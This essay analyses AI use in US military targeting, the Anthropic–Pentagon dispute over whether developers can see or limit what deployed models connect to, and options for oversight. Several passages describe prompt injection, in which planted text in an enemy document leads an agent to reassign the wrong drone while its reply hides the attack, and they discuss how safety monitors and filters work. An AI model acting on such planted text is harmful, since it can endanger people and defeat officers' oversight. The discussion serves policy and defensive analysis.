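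The pace of the war with Iran shows how much this could matter. According to CSIS, the United States used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages at least one target every 86 seconds. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, so it doesn't prove that proper checks were impossible.

The time available to approve each target depends heavily on how many people approved the strikes, and that number is not public. If 5 people had shared the work around the clock, each could have spent about 7 minutes on a target. With 50 people, it would have been 72 minutes. Many of the targets were probably also on lists that planners had prepared and reviewed before the war began, as is usual for the first day of an air campaign. Planners can check fixed sites such as air bases weeks ahead, but they can't do this for a mobile launcher that appears the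 same day, and hurried approval is most dangerous for targets like this.

CSIS's account compares a targeting cell of roughly 20 people with an earlier one of over 2,000. The comparison comes from US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show how many people approved strikes on Iran.

Faster targeting doesn't have to mean less judgement for each target, which is a better reply for the Pentagon than pointing out that a human was involved. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said in March that before such software, analysts spent about 3% of their time on analysis and 97% on getting the data together. If a target took five hours, that would mean about 9 minutes of analysis. If software cut the total to 30 minutes, the analyst could still spend 9 minutes on analysis and have 21 left for collecting data.

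The effect of saving time depends on whether commanders use it to examine each target for longer or to ask for more targets. Collecting data by hand also had a hidden benefit, since an analyst who copied a location from one system to another might notice that the two disagreed. According to the CSIS account, MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But its evidence for the benefits of MSS covers speed, staff numbers and how many targets the system can handle. It doesn't include how often the people using MSS were right, or how often they rejected what the system proposed.

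A model's conversational summary is a poor basis for an officer's approval. In most of the competition's situations, a successful attack left no sign in the agent's reply, so a user who read only the reply would have had no reason to object. A record of the agent's tool calls might have revealed the attack, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such records too long and complicated for people to inspect in practice.

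Palantir's confirmation form is better than that because it shows the values the platform will submit. If a misdirected agent's message to Captain Reyes says Drone 4 but the agent enters Drone 2, she can see the number on the form. The form doesn't show why the agent chose that drone, or that the choice came from a sentence in an enemy document. To judge that, she would need the source displayed next to the proposed action and enough time to read it.

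Requiring more confirmations won't necessarily help. An officer who has to approve every change to a map will soon approve them all without looking, even the important ones. It would probably be safer to let the agent make small, reversible changes alone and require approval only for the few that could hurt someone. The builder then has to know which changes are small, and reassigning a drone may look routine even when it leaves a convoy unprotected.

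Commands could measure how well their officers check the AI's recommendations. CSIS recommends studies of how AI affects the quality of decisions as well as their speed, and an exercise would be a good place to run one. The organisers could plant errors in the recommendations, such as a school listed as a barracks, and count how many the officers catch at different speeds. If the officers caught nine out of ten at 20 targets a day but only half at 200, the commander would know that 200 was too many.

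## Whether a developer can know or limit what its model is connected to

A commander could learn from an exercise like that how well her officers check a model's proposals, but the company that trained the model would learn the results only if the military shared them. The same is true of nearly everything else about a model on a classified network, including which feeds and tools it has. The developers' case for keeping some say assumes that they can at least find out what their models are connected to, but sworn evidence from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that Anthropic could not.

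### What Anthropic could see

Every request to the model contains a description of the agent's tools, and whoever runs the model's servers could in principle read it. If a business uses Claude through Anthropic's service, the requests go to Anthropic. On a classified network, somebody else runs the model and the requests stay on that network.

Even the full text of the requests would not fully show a developer what the model is connected to. A tool described as "find vehicles" might query one battalion's trackers or a dozen intelligence feeds, and the model can use it without any information about which.

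According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's part in deploying Claude ended when it handed the model to the department or a main contractor, and it could not see the department's prompts. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April, quotes sworn declarations that the company's staff could not log in to a department system to change or stop a running model, and that there was "no back door or remote kill switch". The company could not patch a deployed model; it had to train a new one, which replaced the old one only after the department had tested and approved it.

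The government's answer changed during the litigation. In March, Emil Michael wrote in his risk assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a later declaration, he described ways the company could affect a model before and after delivery. By the time Judge Lin ruled in August, the government's lawyers in her court no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, but argued that it might secretly alter a model before delivering it.

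Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, at the May hearing in the D.C. Circuit, Judge Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" because the Pentagon would still be worried about an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". These worries are about what Anthropic might build into a model or demand in a contract, and don't depend on Anthropic having any access afterwards.

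The declarations come from Anthropic employees, who had an obvious interest in making the company look harmless. But the department controls the systems and had been auditing Anthropic's technology for intrusions, and it gave Judge Lin no evidence against the technical account. The declarations are therefore strong evidence about Claude on the department's systems in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI, Google or xAI, whose arrangements may differ.

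Winning this point also hurt Anthropic's broader case. To prove that it was no danger to the military, the company had to show that it could not see or stop any use of Claude, including the two uses it had forbidden. If a command had used Claude to track thousands of Americans, Anthropic might not have known until the press reported it.

### The raid that captured Maduro

In early January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir whether the operation had involved Anthropic's AI, according to Fortune's (2026) report on Michael's interview with the All-In podcast. Anthropic has called the question routine. The Pentagon and Palantir took it as a sign that they might lose access to the model.

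Judge Lin's order probably describes the same episode, although it does not name the operation. Michael had written that Anthropic's leaders questioned a use of Claude that the contract clearly permitted. He later explained that he meant a comment by one unnamed executive to a software vendor. Judge Lin could not tell from the administrative record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, thought the operation immoral or illegal, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Dario Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection before the department acted against the company.

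The D.C. Circuit relied on a version of events that is worse for Anthropic. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the September ruling, the government had evidence that Anthropic "asserted" that a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. The word "potential" suggests the operation had not yet happened, so this may have been a separate incident. If it was the same incident, the two courts understood the company's words very differently, one as a question about the operation and the other as a claim that it was a breach of contract.

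Both sides agree that Anthropic asked Palantir about the operation. It would have had little reason to ask if it could see its model's feeds and tools. Claude's role remains unclear. It might have summarised reports in the weeks before the raid, or it might have helped to direct the raid itself, so the episode doesn't show whether either of Anthropic's two limits was at stake.

The Pentagon had some reason to be alarmed. Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on its classified systems at the time, as Anthropic pointed out in its complaint, and a supplier that asks about a secret raid may object to the next one. But a developer that can't see the network has few ways to check whether its contract is being followed other than asking the companies that run the platform. If the military treats such questions as threats, developers will probably stop asking them.

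### Seven ways to limit a deployed model

Anthropic could not see what its model was connected to because of one particular set of arrangements. A developer that wants more influence has seven main options, most of which affect the model's output more than its connections.

| Means | Does it limit data and tools? | Does it work on a classified network run by others? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Yes, if they name data or tools, which published terms rarely do | Only if the customer and the integrator keep to them |
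| Training the model to refuse | Partly, since the model may decline to request a tool it recognises | Yes, for as long as the customer uses that model |
| Filters beside the model | Partly, if they check requests for tools as well as text | Only if the developer controls them or sees the results |
| Choosing where the model runs | No, only the hardware | Only if the customer complies |
| Cleared staff | No, but they may be able to see the connections | Only if the department lets them in |
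| Withholding an update | No | The old model keeps running |
| Withdrawal | Yes, but it ends every use at once | Only when the customer removes the model |

Contract terms could in principle give a developer the most control over a model's connections, because a contract can name any feed or tool. But Judge Lin's account of the facts doesn't describe Anthropic reviewing a proposed data feed or refusing a tool. The closest thing to a review in her order is the telephone call that Michael objected to, which would have been about a use of the model rather than a connection to data or tools.

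Training is the only technical limit that stays with the model wherever it is deployed. A model's request to use a tool is output like any other, so a developer can train the model to decline to make certain requests, such as one to launch a weapon. But the model has to recognise the tool from its description. If a builder names the tool "submit task" and lists its inputs as a number and a grid reference, the description gives little indication that the tool launches a weapon. Even if the model refuses, the tool remains connected, so an officer can still use it directly, as can any other model.

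Training a model to refuse requests can also block legitimate users, as it did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because a model cannot verify who is asking. Developers can also train a model to refuse less, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, which works with classified material that ordinary versions may refuse to handle. The department tests every new version, so it can reject a model whose refusals it dislikes. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that relies on training also takes a legal risk.

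A filter running alongside the model could in theory detect misuse that training cannot address, because it can compare many requests over time. The commercial version of Claude has filters that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor, which gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything. The scores recorded on the network might have revealed a use that Anthropic had forbidden, but Judge Lin noted that the company could not see them.

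In its published terms, OpenAI claims much more control over its own filters. If it receives the results, it will know more about how the military uses its models than Anthropic ever did. But results from a classified network would probably be classified too, so only OpenAI's cleared employees could see them.

A developer's best hope of finding out what data and tools its model is connected to is cleared staff, who could look at an agent's settings or ask the people who built it. Anthropic had the necessary clearances, and the Pentagon had granted it a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. But when Michael suggested that cleared engineers could interfere, Anthropic replied that only the department could give them access, and that they would work under the department's oversight and do only what it wanted.

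If one of those engineers, while fixing a fault, notices that Claude can search a file of Americans' phone locations, she can raise it with the official who supervises her. She probably can't tell the colleagues who wrote Anthropic's usage policy, because the file's existence may be secret. This arrangement is good for catching mistakes the department wants to fix, but it's a poor way to enforce a company's terms against the department.

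The last two means are threats more than limits. A company that withholds its next model leaves the current one running with all its tools. The pressure builds only as rival models improve, although that may not take long. Michael told reporters that the lead among developers changes every month, or even every week. A developer also cannot use an update to bargain over a single feed without withholding the update's other improvements.

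Withdrawing the model is an even blunter measure. A company that suddenly withdrew its model from a command center during a war could get people killed, and Anthropic never proposed to do so. In February, it promised to help the department move to another supplier and to keep its models available "for as long as required". This was responsible, but it also gave the department the time it needed to replace Anthropic without disruption.

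### The replacement of Claude in the Maven Smart System

Trump ordered the phase-out of Claude on February 27. On September 10, Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of the work on its classified systems off Claude. Vincent reported that all of the work in MSS and Palantir's other software had moved "months ago". If "months" means at least two, the switch in MSS took less than four and a half months, in a year when the number of people with access to the system doubled.

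That speed fits the view that data connections and tools belong to the platform, as they do in Palantir's commercial product. If the new models had needed their own feeds, the work would probably have taken much longer. Michael also talked about the models as if they were interchangeable. He said users of MSS liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Claude.

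Michael's remarks are not proof, because he did not discuss feeds or tools. Language models were still a fairly recent addition to MSS, so the move may have been quick partly because there was little to transfer. Michael was also the official who had fallen out with Anthropic, so he had good reason to make its departure sound easy.

If the connections did stay in place, a developer's conditions apply only while its model is in use. ChatGPT and Grok could take over any feed or tool that Claude had been using in MSS, and OpenAI and xAI may have had no part in choosing it. If Anthropic had persuaded the department to detach a phone-record search tool from Claude, a builder could have attached it to Grok the same day.

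One developer's refusal therefore mostly determines whose model does the work. That may be enough for a company that worries about its own responsibility or thinks its model is not reliable enough for the job. It prevents the use only if the other suppliers also refuse or there are no others. Anthropic was close to being the only supplier in January. Michael has since said that the department's reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the department now uses several.

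### What a swap has to retest

Permissions should need little retesting after a swap, but the model's behaviour within them can change a great deal. Before an agent goes back into use with a new model, someone would need to check at least four things:

- Whether it picks the right tool and fills in the right values. Instructions that a builder refined over months with Claude may work less well with Grok.
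- How it reports fields that a filter has emptied.
- Whether it asks when a request is ambiguous. In Palantir's commercial product, a swap that moves an agent into native mode removes its tool for doing so.
- How easily planted text misdirects it. Models differ widely in this, so a swap could greatly increase the risk without changing a single permission.

Small differences in error rates between models take a lot of testing to find. Suppose one model reassigns the wrong drone in 1% of tasks and another does so in 2%. By the usual statistical standards, testers would need to give each model about 2,300 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software can run the tasks overnight, but someone who knows which drone is correct has to write the answers first.

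The department tests each new Claude model by comparing its answers with earlier results and with human answers, which covers part of this. The comparison works well for summaries. For agents, testers also need a working copy of the tools that isn't connected to anything real, because a request may contain wrong values even when the text around it reads well.

The preferences that Michael reported can't replace such tests. An officer may well like an answer that came back in four seconds but left out half the records, since she can't see what is missing. Published error rates for the same tasks before and after the switch would be far more useful.

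Anthropic knew a lot about how Claude fails. When the military replaces Claude with another developer's model, much of that knowledge no longer applies. The new developer can't test its model on kinds of tools it has never heard of, so it can replace that knowledge only if someone tells it which tools the model is now connected to. This may be the most practical reason for the military to share that information.

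### Open-weight models

A developer can also give up technical control from the start by publishing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer then does not receive users' requests on its servers, cannot use updates as leverage, and cannot take the model back. It can attach conditions in a licence, but it may never learn who is using the model.

Anthropic had no more access to Claude on a classified network than an open-weight developer has to its model once a customer is running it. But Anthropic had a contract with known partners, and the department depended on Anthropic for the next version. An open-weight developer's customer can also retrain the model, so a competent engineer can remove even the refusals trained into it.

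This appeals to the Pentagon because no company can disable a model stored on the military's own computers, so such a model almost automatically satisfies that part of Trump's June memorandum. In Palantir's commercial product, an administrator could also register such a model and give it more sensitive data than any other model, and no developer would be in a position to object.

Palantir and Anthropic disagree publicly about open weights, though not mainly over military use. Palantir signed a letter supporting open-weight models, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, criticised resistance to them, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*. Amodei replied that Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models, but that safety testing should be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Palantir's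 position also suits its business, because if customers can get a good model for free, more of the value lies in the platform that connects it to their data.

NVIDIA and Reflection, two of the eight companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May, have backed open-weight models. It is unclear whether any such model runs in MSS. If the military does move toward using them, it will also have to do all of the testing itself, and no outside party will be obliged to warn it about a fault.

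### What a real say would require

To have a real say in what its model is connected to, a developer would need to know about a connection and be able to do something about it. Several arrangements could make this possible, and they differ considerably in how much they would require of the Pentagon.

The mildest option is for the department to give a developer's cleared staff a list of the kinds of data the model can read and the kinds of action it can request, without naming sources or operations. An entry might be "purchased location data, counts only" or "orders to uncrewed vehicles, with confirmation". The developer could then warn that the model often confuses grid references, or ask why the model needs individual phone records, but would have no power to stop anything.

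A stronger right would require the department to notify the developer before connecting a new category of tool. The developer would have perhaps 30 days to test its model on that kind of tool and report the results, though the department could waive the delay in an emergency. The strongest version would let the developer approve or refuse whole categories. The parties would settle these in the contract before anyone used the model, so an officer in the middle of an operation would never have to call the company. Michael found the need for such calls the most objectionable feature of the exception procedure.

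His broader objection would remain. The Pentagon sees any condition beyond what the law requires as a veto over operations, and an approval right is such a condition, even if the parties agree on it a year in advance. After the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that the military "needs full access" to any model in its sensitive systems and that operational control does not belong to "a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

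Nobody can foresee every operation, which is a serious argument against letting a developer refuse to connect its model to a category of data. A contract that bars a model from phone data, for example, might stop planners from using it to find hostages. The argument is much weaker against giving the developer a list of what its model is connected to, because that takes no decision away from a commander.

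A handful of people at a developer can probably be trusted with a summary of what its model is connected to, if they have the same clearance as the contractor employees who hold the full configuration. The Pentagon could object that a list of these connections is dangerous because it would show an enemy what American agents watch and what they overlook. Michael has raised Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals as a risk, although Anthropic replied that many leading AI companies employ them. But the department already trusts private companies with this information. Palantir builds the platform, and its staff presumably know a good deal about what is connected to it.

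Even Anthropic, the developer that fought hardest for a say, has asked for less than this. It proposed contract language disavowing any operational veto, and suggested in its brief that the department could have restricted Claude only on the systems that might plausibly involve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The department would have operated those restrictions itself.

A third party, such as an inspector general's office, could avoid some of the mistrust by comparing a deployed model's settings with its contract terms and telling the developer only whether they match. The developer would learn no secrets and hold no veto, and the department would not have to rely on the developer's discretion. But the inspector would need terms that describe data and tools precisely, and would have little to check in a contract that permits any lawful use.
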